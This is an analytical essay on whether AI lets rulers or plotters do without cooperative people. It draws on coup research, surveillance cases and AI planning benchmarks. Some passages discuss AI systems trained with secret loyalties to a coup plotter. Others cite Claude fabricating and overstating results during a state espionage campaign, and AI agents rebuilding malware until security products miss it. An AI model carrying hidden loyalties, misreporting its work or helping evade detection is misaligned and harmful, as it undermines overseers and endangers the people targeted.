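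The sceptic also assumes that a plotter can simply hire a strategist. A human strategist is one of the people whose cooperation the plot needs, and knows more of the plan than almost anyone else. Suppose a plot needs five people, and four of them each have a 95% chance of complying. If the fifth is a constitutional lawyer who is as likely to refuse as to help, the chance that all five comply is 41%. Replacing the lawyer with an AI that does not refuse raises it to 81%. If the lawyer were as willing as the others, the chance would already be 77%, and the AI would add little. Capable advisers who will also keep an illegal plan secret may be scarce in a mature democracy, even though capable advisers are common. An autocrat who must trade competence for loyalty when choosing human advisers has a further reason to prefer a machine.

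The benefit would also depend on who is directing the AI. A president who has spent thirty years in politics already knows which judges and party leaders might resist him. The chief executive of an AI company may know very little about armies or legislatures, and would normally have the best AI before anyone else, so strategic advice would probably help him more. But he would begin without the president's legal authority or troops.

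The sceptic is largely right about a president who already commands obedient robots, since an ordinary strategist would be enough for him. Better advice matters more in a long contest with courts, parties and rival officials, where a small advantage at each step could add up. Wide access to good AI strategists would help the opposition too. If its lawyers could consult a system as good as the president's, he would lose most of that advantage, though he would still control the police.

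## The view that dependence on people only moves

A president who controls the police still depends on police officers. If he replaces his staff with AI, he depends on whoever keeps the AI working, so sceptics conclude that automation only changes whom he depends on. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) makes this argument about engineers, and Lian makes a similar one about the police and soldiers who act on what the AI finds.

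### What the engineers control

Some rulers hope to automate much of government. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

Gunitsky objects that the ruler cannot judge the work of the engineers who build, maintain and retrain such systems. A ruler with no technical training can find out whether a general has taken a town, but he will struggle to tell whether an engineer has changed the score at which the software reports a meeting as suspicious.

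Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians". The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperors, but in the second century it auctioned the empire to the highest bidder. The engineers decide which information reaches the ruler, in what form, and which threats the system flags. They can also adjust the software that selects which posts to suppress and whom to arrest, and they could do so without anyone in the palace noticing.

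Gunitsky and Schneier illustrate this with the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023, when Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler would get this information from software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours, or make the recognition system fail at the wrong moment. They point out that the Praetorian Guard could replace Nero without killing him, by abandoning him for a rival.

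The ruler would find such a betrayal hard to prove, since prediction software always makes some mistakes and a deliberately withheld alert looks much like an honest mistake. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, described one source of honest mistakes to the China scholar Rory Truex, crediting the idea to Eddie Yang of Purdue University. A censorship model learns from examples of sensitive posts, but censorship and fear keep those examples scarce. In a crisis people suddenly write things that were rare in its training examples, and the model misses them. The ruler would then need his engineers to retrain it quickly, just when a challenger had most reason to bribe them.

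He could not dismiss them in quieter times either. Roberts describes surveillance as a game of cat and mouse, in which people learn what the system detects and change their behaviour. Somebody then has to keep updating the software.

Russia's treatment of its IT specialists suggests that rulers recognise their dependence on such people. When many of them began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government let tech workers defer conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, the government fully exempted IT workers from it. An AI system may need only a few engineers, but Gunitsky points out that a regime cannot know in advance which ones, and cannot train replacements quickly, so it has to keep all of its engineers.

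The Russian case shows that engineers have bargaining power, but they gained privileges for themselves without limiting the war or repression. The Praetorians also had more influence over who was emperor than over how he treated his subjects. Dependence on engineers can therefore make a ruler less secure without making anyone else safer.

### When the engineers work for a company

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI themselves, so Gunitsky expects them to rent it from abroad. The UAE's largest AI project is a data centre in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate under American law.

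Rulers have often preferred foreign guards, because foreigners have no local following and no relatives in rival factions. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid the company of Erik Prince, an American military contractor, half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. But Gunitsky argues that the Varangians had nobody else to protect them, whereas an American AI company answers to the most powerful state in the world. Renting AI may lower the risk of a palace coup, but it gives a foreign government influence over the ruler.

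The United States showed in June 2026 how suddenly it could cut off access to AI models. According to Schneier, Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June, and three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut the model off for everyone. Gunitsky adds that the order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models and lasted until 30 June. A foreign ministry that ran on those models would have lost them for about two and a half weeks. However, the US government was restricting Fable as a dangerous munition, not responding to how any customer treated its own citizens. A supplier's government might leave a repressive ally's systems running.

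A ruler could reduce this risk by using a model whose developer has released it openly. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) points out that anyone can modify the leading Chinese models for their own needs. A copy on the ruler's own computers would keep working whatever a foreign government decided. But it would come with the Chinese Communist Party's censorship, which he might not want, and he would again depend on Gunitsky's local engineers to adapt and maintain it.

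The Chinese Communist Party depends on China's AI companies. Private firms such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the country's most advanced models. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance*, a July 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, describes how the Party has hired corporations to monitor public opinion online and spot trouble before it spreads.

So far this dependence does not seem to have let the companies refuse much, and firms with their staff and offices in China are easy to punish. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of political communication, told Truex that once the government required AI models to censor their answers, the models stopped responding to questions about banned topics. The internet regulator also regularly reports corrections it has ordered companies to make.

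But censorship is unusually easy to check, because an inspector can type in a forbidden question and read the answer. He has no equally simple way to test whether an alert about a rebellious general will arrive on time. The Chinese evidence therefore shows that a state can command the companies it depends on when it can see what they do, but Gunitsky and Schneier worry mostly about work the ruler cannot see.

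### Seeing is not enforcing

Even perfectly loyal engineers would give the ruler only information, and as Lian argues, people must still act on it. For example, a policeman who has a suspect's name and address can falsely report that nobody was at home.

In two Russian cases in Global Voices' report, the state still needed people to prosecute the offenders, sentence them and enforce the sentences after it had identified them. In February 2026 a 15-year-old girl wrote the name of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop in a district that anti-extremism officers were monitoring. She received 70 hours of compulsory labour. A pensioner identified from surveillance footage received three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Everyone needed to carry out these steps apparently did their job, so the cases also show that a state's dependence on people is no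 protection when those people cooperate.

Lian expects AI to burden autocrats in ways they do not foresee. One plausible burden is that better surveillance gives the police more to do. In the earlier invented example, the software could give the police either about 100,900 names or about 1,500. If a team of four officers can make two arrests a day, arresting everyone on the long list within a week would take about 29,000 officers, and the short list about 430. The ruler could choose the 430 for their loyalty, but to find 29,000 he would have to use many whose loyalty he had never tested.

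The same arithmetic counts against Lian. More accurate software would find more of the real opponents with a shorter list, so the state would need fewer officers. Surveillance can also replace some enforcement, because people who know the state can identify them afterwards may never write on the bus stop. Global Voices argues that such a state no longer needs to show force constantly. But that only works while people believe the police will come. If officers in one city openly refused to make arrests, cameras elsewhere would frighten people less.

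China's leaders seem to see the problem much as Lian does. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes the present system as corrupt, costly and dependent on a lot of human labour. He writes that the Party wants a system that needs few people, with AI operating drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. Machines are much worse at detaining people than at recognising them, and such a system is still only an ambition.

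### Whether a few people are easier to control

Davidson and colleagues could reply that a ruler is much better off depending on a dozen engineers than on 100,000 officials. With $100 million for bonuses, he could give each official $1,000 or each engineer more than $8 million. Giving each engineer one guard in each of three daily shifts would take 36 guards, while doing the same for the officials would take 300,000.

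AI could do much of the watching too. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls officials who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate democracy's "quiet sentinels". She warns that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root them out unless democracies respond with new legal protections. Engineers' messages and bank accounts would be just as easy to search. But some of those engineers may run the search software and might quietly remove their own names from the results, whereas officials needed political pressure to get rid of the Zero Trust system that was monitoring them.

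The engineers Gunitsky describes could turn on the ruler by refusing to work or by sabotage, and sabotage may take far fewer people. Suppose there are twelve engineers, any three of them can keep the system running, and each independently has a 5% chance of turning against the ruler. At least ten would have to refuse to work to shut the system down, which is practically impossible unless they coordinate. Sabotage may need only one person with the right access, and the chance that at least one of the twelve turns is 46%.

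The ruler can defend himself against sabotage without understanding the engineers' work. He could split them into two teams of six, have each team process the same messages and footage on separate systems, and ask an aide to compare the alerts. A saboteur could then hide an alert only with help from the other team. The chance that both teams contain someone who has turned against him is about 7%. This assumes that the engineers decide independently, so the figure would be too low if they all came to think that the ruler was about to lose. Running two systems also costs more and leaves fewer people to repair each one.

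Gunitsky and Schneier are therefore most convincing about a ruler who relies on one system and one team. A careful ruler could make betrayal much harder, but he would first have to recognize the risk.

### If AI does the engineering

Gunitsky limits his claim about engineers to "the foreseeable future", and he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. If companies automate AI research first, as Davidson and colleagues expect, engineers may be among the first people a ruler can do without, while he still needs people to make arrests.

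A ruler who cannot tell whether a human engineer has altered the alerts cannot tell whether an AI engineer has done so either. He would have to trust the company that trained the AI, which could have given it a secret loyalty. For the UAE, that company would probably be foreign. Automation would therefore shift power from local engineers to the supplier, which supports Gunitsky's claim that dependence on people keeps moving.

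His argument is weaker when the principal is the head of the company that makes the AI, because that person has no outside supplier. The company head also has less need to trust engineers blindly, since he may understand their work and can hire the best people to check it. He would still need police or soldiers, or machines in their place.

### How few people, and whether they can act together

Gunitsky speaks only of "a small staff". *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online forum post, guesses that the most effective nations would need between ten and 999 powerful people in technology, and between 1,000 and 99,999 exceptionally skilled engineers. That guess is about nations competing with each other, and a ruler who only wants to keep a system running could manage with far fewer engineers. The number would also vary between countries. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor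 democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that the political effects of AI depend heavily on what a state's institutions can already do and on the strength of civil society.

The sceptics' view would be right if rulers still needed hundreds or thousands of people with rare skills, and those people could talk to each other without the ruler listening. They would also have to be willing to use their position to restrain him, rather than just ask for higher pay or sell their help to a rival. Lian's version depends on similar conditions for the police, who are easier to replace individually but too numerous for a ruler to choose them all for loyalty.

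Davidson and colleagues would be right if the ruler depended on only a handful of people, whom he could watch, pay and set against each other, or if he had AI that could reliably check other AI for him. Intermediate numbers are harder to judge, because a smaller group can agree more easily but is also easier to watch. Twelve engineers could meet privately and agree to shut the system down, which 100,000 officials could never do, but any one of the twelve could report the plan to the ruler.

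## Whether reluctant people have stopped coups and repression

Generals and ministers have sometimes refused to cooperate with rulers who needed them, and twelve engineers who shut down a ruler's systems would be doing the same. If such refusals have rarely stopped a coup or a massacre, replacing the people who could refuse with AI would do little to make either more likely to succeed.

### What autocrats owe their allies

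The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that autocrats face threats from both the people they rule and the allies they rule with. He found that of 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32.

An autocrat may promise his generals and other allies a say in government, but no court will enforce the promise. They can only threaten to overthrow him. A failed attempt could get them killed, and they cannot easily see how much power he is taking, so they may let small steps pass, such as a new intelligence service that reports to him alone. Each step makes rebellion harder, until they can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik thinks ruling parties and councils help the allies because regular meetings let them see what the ruler is doing and object early.

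On this account, a fairly small group of colleagues restrains an autocrat, because each of them controls something he needs. A general whose troops obey him personally can bargain because he could lead them in a rebellion, which he could not do with machines that obeyed only the ruler.

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues model how much a ruler must spend to keep this support. They define the selectorate as everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition as the part of it whose support the ruler must keep. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be all the party's members and the coalition a few hundred generals and officials.

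Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to hand out and relies on a coalition of 100 people drawn from a selectorate of 10,000. A rival promises to share the whole sum among his own coalition of 100, or $1 million each. But he can choose them from all 10,000, so a member who deserts to him has only a 1% chance of a place, worth $10,000 on average. The ruler can keep his supporters by paying each slightly more than that, about $1 million in all, and spend the other $99 million as he likes. With a coalition of 5,000, a deserter would have a 50% chance of $20,000, so each member would still want about $10,000, but the total would be $50 million. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a ruler with a large coalition does better to spend on things that benefit everybody, such as roads and courts.

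AI that shrank the coalition would seem to make loyalty cheaper only if the people who remained were easy to replace. Suppose the ruler needed just ten engineers, and only twenty people in the country could do the work. A deserter would have an even chance of getting one of the rival's ten places, each worth $10 million. Each engineer would therefore want $5 million to stay loyal, and the ruler would again pay $50 million in total.

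In the example, coalition members desert only for a better offer, never because an order disgusts them, so a ruler with enough money can always keep them. In Svolik's account, insiders who remove an autocrat mostly replace him with another. Both theories explain why rulers need allies, but neither gives much reason to expect those allies to protect anyone else.

### How few supporters a coup needs

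About half of the coup attempts in two separate datasets succeeded. Naunihal Singh counted 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021), Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz counted 477 attempts up to 2017, of which 229 succeeded.

A coup attempt's chances depended heavily on who led it. Albrecht and colleagues classed 191 attempts as the work of elite officers, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas. These succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for the other 286 attempts, which were led by officers outside the political elite. Singh argues that generals have the connections and influence to make a coup look certain to succeed. Generals also command more soldiers, so the gap in success rates does not by itself prove that belief in a coup's success matters more than force.

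Singh's interviews with officers in Ghana give more direct evidence. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, reports that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They considered their own interests and their duty to their soldiers, and joined the side that seemed more likely to win. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz in The Strategy Bridge, adds that officers were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or fire on other units, which is why coups usually kill few people.

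Reluctance to kill can therefore help a plotter. An officer who does not want a gunfight between two battalions will stand aside once the coup looks won, even if he dislikes the people behind it. The compliance model leaves out this effect because it treats refusals as independent.

Davidson told Filan that a tenth of an army could win this way even if most soldiers still prefer the old government, because once the plotters have silenced the key commanders and declared victory, none of those soldiers can safely ask the others. The same fear protects the government before a coup, since a soldier who hates it expects his comrades to arrest him if he acts. The political scientist Erica De Bruin writes, in a book quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, that plotters who have coordinated well in advance may not need to move any troops and can simply announce that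 they have taken power.

Davidson told Filan that if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough for a coup. Systems built to stay out of politics, which designers might think safest, would behave just like the officers who wait to see who wins.

### Where people did get in the way

Some coups have failed even though the plotters controlled the news. Rabinowitz points to Singh's own account of a 1967 attempt in Ghana. The plotters confused senior officers into inaction, but mid-level officers loyal to the government then arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers seized the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach thinks Singh dismissed the role of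 civilians too quickly, and notes that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana.

De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that coup attempts are less likely to succeed when rulers have set up rival security forces alongside the army. She attributed this mainly to some soldiers having a reason to resist, and much less to the forces being unable to coordinate. A few people prepared to fight for the government can therefore make a large difference, even when most are waiting to see who wins.

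Reluctance to join a plot can also protect a tyrant. Orbach writes that the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 believed ordinary soldiers would never follow them while he was alive. Once it was clear he had survived, their support collapsed, although they kept telling other officers that the whole army was behind them.

All these studies cover only attempted coups, so they miss those that fear of refusal prevented. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* reports Singh's finding that 80% of sub-Saharan African countries and 67% of Latin American countries had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000. Mature democracies have had very few. Davidson and colleagues explain this by saying that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If so, refusal has had its greatest effect in countries with few coup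 attempts to study. Mature democracies are also rich and have long traditions of civilian rule, so it is hard to say how much soldiers' loyalty explains the lack of coups.

### When police and soldiers change sides

Most rulers who repress a protest movement already hold power, so refusing orders works differently than it does during a coup. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared major campaigns against states from 1900 to 2006, including movements to overthrow governments, end occupations or secede. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones.

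Stephan and Chenoweth explain the success of nonviolent campaigns partly by defection, when security forces or civil servants stop supporting the government, for example by disobeying orders. A policeman facing armed rebels may die if he hesitates, but when the crowd is unarmed, shooting is harder to justify and he has less to fear from changing sides. Violence against an unarmed crowd can also bring more people onto the streets and divide the government's supporters. They found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when security forces defected.

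A later replication weakens the evidence that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023), Dworschak reran eight statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. In three of them, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant on its own. He also argued that failed nonviolent campaigns are the most likely to be missing from the data, because historians and journalists notice wars and successful revolutions but may overlook peaceful movements that faded away. In the two fullest models, which use 134 campaigns, 29 of 50 nonviolent campaigns and 23 of 84 violent ones succeeded. Dworschak's simulations suggest that adding an average of one failed nonviolent campaign would overturn the main finding.

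One researcher's list of missing South American cases includes eleven nonviolent campaigns, only three of which succeeded, so assuming one extra failure is plausible. Chenoweth has replied that the researcher may have used different criteria for including cases. Dworschak concludes only that the comparison is too fragile to settle whether civil resistance works better than violence, not that civil resistance fails.

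He did not test the claim about defection, which has a different weakness. If soldiers join whoever they expect to win, as Singh argues, some will desert a government because it is already losing. Defections would then be common in successful campaigns even if they caused few of the successes. Defection is probably both a cause of success and a response to it, since the first units to change sides take a risk and make it safer for others to follow.

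### Moscow, Beijing and Seoul

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, whose supporters had gathered at its parliament. Rabinowitz notes that the top military officers backed the plotters. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, Yeltsin's side spread misleading reports that soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and soon lost power.

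Some of the refusal was real. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was to help storm the building, later said they had been unwilling to do it. But the plotters stopped without seeing the whole army refuse, because they could not be sure it would obey. Plotters who knew their machines would obey would not have that doubt.

Two years earlier, the Chinese government had sent troops to clear pro-democracy protesters from central Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. Crowds then blocked the first troops to arrive in May, and the troops pulled back. The army replaced Xu, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. His soldiers went in under other commanders on the night of 3 June, along with units from several other parts of China. The troops killed at least hundreds of people, and some estimates exceed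 2,000.

Xu's refusal ended his career and may have delayed the government, but it saved few if any lives because he was one general among many. The result can be very different when commanders refuse together. In the Philippines in 2001, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, army commanders told President Joseph Estrada that they would no longer follow his orders. He lost office during mass protests, without a conventional military coup.

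South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got in to hold a vote, and about two and a half hours later they unanimously rejected the decree. Yoon lifted it before dawn. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office. The judges found that he had ordered commanders to drag lawmakers out of the building. They attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties half-heartedly. One colonel testified that he had told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge on the way to the Assembly.

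In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, finding that he had sent the troops to paralyse the Assembly. The judges also noted that he had not planned the operation carefully. Even so, the plan might have worked if the soldiers had done what he wanted, because they reached the building while the lawmakers were still gathering. A better plan could have put soldiers in the chamber before the announcement.

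Few of those soldiers openly disobeyed. They moved slowly, avoided hurting people and waited for clearer orders. This was enough because Yoon needed them to act within about two hours. The Chinese government could wait two weeks and bring in other units. Slow compliance can therefore defeat a plan that depends on surprise, but a government that already controls the army can usually work around it.

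### How often people obey

These cases are famous partly because somebody refused. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told 40 men, who thought they were taking part in a study of learning, to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an actor. An experimenter in a lab coat told the men to go on whenever they hesitated, and 26 of the 40 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

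That figure comes from one version of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. Obedience varied greatly with the setup. When participants did only a secondary task while somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end, but only 4 of 40 did when two supposed fellow participants walked out.

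Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's records in 2020 and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Milgram's best-known figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. But his participants could leave at any time and keep their payment, while soldiers and police officers can go to prison for refusing orders, as Xu did. Many also believe the people they are arresting are dangerous.

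The experiment with the secondary task is the closest match to most work in a repressive state. A clerk who matches names to addresses never sees the arrest and can tell himself that a judge will correct any mistake. If most clerks comply, replacing them with AI removes few refusals, though it may still save the ruler a lot of money. The version with the two rebels suggests that open refusal spreads, as Singh's account of coups would also predict. A ruler therefore has good reason to hide the first refusal or to keep away anyone who might refuse first.

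### Seizing power and holding it

A coup can need very few active helpers. Where coups are common, a plotter with human soldiers already has a roughly even chance of success, and machines would replace only a small number of recruits. He would still have to persuade everyone else to stand aside, although having a force he knew would fight might make him more convincing.

Machines would replace about as many of a coup plotter's recruits in a mature democracy as in a coup-prone country. But in a mature democracy even those few recruits may be impossible to find today, and anyone the plotter asks might report him. A few battalions of obedient machines would remove this obstacle, which has probably prevented most attempts. The comparison therefore supports Davidson and colleagues' fear about stable countries, where their evidence from past coups is thinnest.

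Holding power takes far more people than seizing it, because somebody has to collect taxes, run the ports and police the streets every day. Davidson gave Filan the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. Its soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and the country could not function while so many people were unwilling to cooperate.

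AI would therefore replace the most people in the work of holding power. But most of them would be clerks, analysts and inspectors who were unlikely to refuse orders, or who could at most slow things down. The refusals that have threatened rulers came mainly from senior allies who could organise a replacement and from armed units facing a crowd, and both groups are a small part of any state's workforce. A ruler who automated only his tax offices and archives would save many salaries, but his soldiers might still refuse an order to shoot.

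## How much planning the AI's share of the work requires

A tax office is already set up to deal with clerks' mistakes. Each clerk handles one stage of a return, a supervisor reviews doubtful returns, and bad files go back to the clerk. If a ruler replaced the clerks with AI and kept the supervisors, the AI would not need to know his aims or follow a long plan. It would need to get most stages right, and its mistakes would have to be ones a supervisor could catch.

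An AI system's planning skill may therefore matter little when a person supplies the plan. The claim holds up well for strategic planning, at least in state misuse, but less well for task planning, because an AI that can repair its own mistakes needs fewer supervisors, and so fewer people who could refuse.

### How well language models plan

For several years researchers had good evidence that language models planned badly. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) tested models on the kinds of puzzle used in competitions for planning software. In Blocksworld, for example, the model reads a description of some blocks on a table and must list the moves that would build a particular stack. A program checks whether the moves are legal and produce the right stack. Even the best models of the time did poorly.

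Valmeekam's group at Arizona State University, led by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, then tested how much a checker could help. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld puzzles alone. GPT-4 solved 82% of a sample of 50 when a program reported the errors in each plan and let it try again, up to 15 times. When the researchers replaced the familiar words with meaningless ones and left the logic unchanged, GPT-4 solved only 10%, even with the checker.

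Newer models do much better. In 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, found that GPT-5 solved about as many competition problems as a standard planning program. Disguising the words hurt GPT-5 less than it had hurt earlier models. The early results therefore no longer support a general claim that language models cannot plan, and GPT-5 is already an old model by October 2026.

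The puzzles also leave out most of what makes political planning hard. The model knows every relevant fact, each move has a fixed result, and nobody is trying to stop it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could plan a coup, and a low score reveals little about whether it could do a clerk's job under supervision.

### What happens when a person checks the work

Suppose a job has 40 steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If nobody checks the work and any mistake ruins it, the job succeeds about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). If a person checks each step and has the AI retry any that fail, the same AI will finish the job, needing on average about 42 attempts at individual steps (40 ÷ 0.95).

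The person can also check less often and have the AI redo everything since the last check if something is wrong.

| When the person checks | Average number of inspections | Average number of steps the AI carries out |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 42 | 42 |
| After every 10 steps | 7 | 67 |
| After every 20 steps | 6 | 112 |
| Only at the end | 8 | 311 |

Checking every 10 steps avoids most of the inspections but requires about 60% more AI work, which is usually cheap. Checking only at the end saves nothing further, because the AI usually has to repeat the whole job several times.

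These figures hold only if the person notices every failure. If he checks each step but misses one failure in ten, the job still succeeds about 81% of the time. The AI must also be able to undo a failed step. Nobody can undo an arrest that warns the rest of a network, so a careful supervisor would check before such a step. Finally, a retry must be as likely to succeed as the first attempt. GPT-4's results on the disguised puzzles show that this assumption can be badly wrong. If the AI cannot do a step at all, retrying won't help and a person has to do it.

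Supervision also requires staff. Suppose an interior ministry wants 10,000 files on citizens every month, and each takes a clerk 20 hours. If clerks work 150 hours a month, the ministry needs about 1,330 of them. If AI carries out the 40 steps and a supervisor spends two minutes checking each attempt at a step, the ministry needs about 94 supervisors. If supervisors instead check every 10 steps and take five minutes each time, it needs 37.

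Those 37 people know more about the plan than the clerks did, because each sees whole files. If the work had to stay secret, and each person independently had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all 94 supervisors would comply is less than 1%, and the chance that all 37 people would is about 15%. An AI that made fewer mistakes, or caught more of its own, would further reduce the number of people needed. Task planning therefore matters to the ruler because it determines how many people he still has to trust.

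However, the ruler may need less checking than this. When software wrongly lists a man as a suspect, the mistake harms the man far more than the ministry, so a ruler who does not mind punishing the wrong people can do without many of the supervisors who check the software's work.

### What time horizons measure

The usual measure of how long a job AI can do alone is the time horizon. The testing organisation METR estimates it from tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people a known length of time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

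Horizons at 80% are much shorter than at 50%. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The UK AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. Extrapolating at that pace, the 80% horizon would have reached between two and three hours by October 2026, but this is not a measurement.

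A 50% horizon of 16 hours means that the model fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Nobody points out mistakes during the test, so the result is a poor guide to supervised work. If a supervisor split a 16-hour job into 36 pieces of 27 minutes and the AI got each piece right 80% of the time, it would need about 45 attempts. At five minutes per check, the supervisor would spend less than four hours checking. Even the November 2025 model could have finished most jobs of this length this way, provided somebody could split them up and recognise a bad piece.

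Time horizons can also overstate how useful AI is. METR's tasks have clear goals and results that can be scored, but a clerk compiling a file on a suspect has to decide whether two bank accounts under the same name belong to the same man, and may never find out whether he was right.

### Who did what in an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of supervised AI in a state operation. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, was using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

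People chose the targets and decided when to go from looking for weaknesses to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to reach sensitive systems, and which data to take. Claude looked for the weaknesses, wrote and tested the attack code, sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, and kept notes that let another operator take over. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours to extract a database, and a person worked for five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, Claude worked roughly 20 to 25 minutes for every minute a person worked.

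The operators put their checks before the steps they could not undo. A failed search can go unnoticed, but an attack may alert the victim. According to the trade publication AI News, people stepped in at only four to six points in each campaign.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number and pattern of requests, so the figure measures activity. The minutes a person spent choosing a target may have mattered more than hours of scanning. Anthropic does not say how many operators there were, so it is impossible to calculate how many hackers Claude replaced. The company also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use AI too.

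Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work. The operators were reviewing Claude's own write-ups, so they could not easily see these errors and had to validate everything it claimed. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Errors are even harder to catch when the AI works quickly. At its peak Claude made several requests a second, too fast for anyone to follow as it happened, and Davidson and colleagues expect far more advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

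The case is evidence that task planning matters. Claude broke each attack into smaller jobs and gave them to other copies of itself, while ordinary software tracked progress and moved the campaign from one phase to the next. A model that could not divide up the work this way would have needed many more people to direct it. Claude did not need a view about which governments China should spy on, or why.

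In some work, AI can also do the checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, whose AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malicious software. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the software until it was no longer recognised. People intervened mainly to refine the instructions. This works because a failure is easy to detect and does little harm before anyone has used the software. The ministry with its 10,000 files could not use this method, because no program can test whether a man really leads the opposition.

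Anthropic also reviewed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users are no longer set apart by technical skill but by orchestration, the ability to organise AI systems into a larger operation. A person can supply much of that ability, but needs less of it when the AI is better at organising its own work.

### Who did what in influence operations

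Propaganda has needed less from AI. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank aimed at Latin America, the Social Research Center. According to Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026), they posed as an invented woman, Mia Clark, and recruited local staff, some of whom interviewed experts and wrote analyses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that these employees produced most of the think tank's original material, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians.

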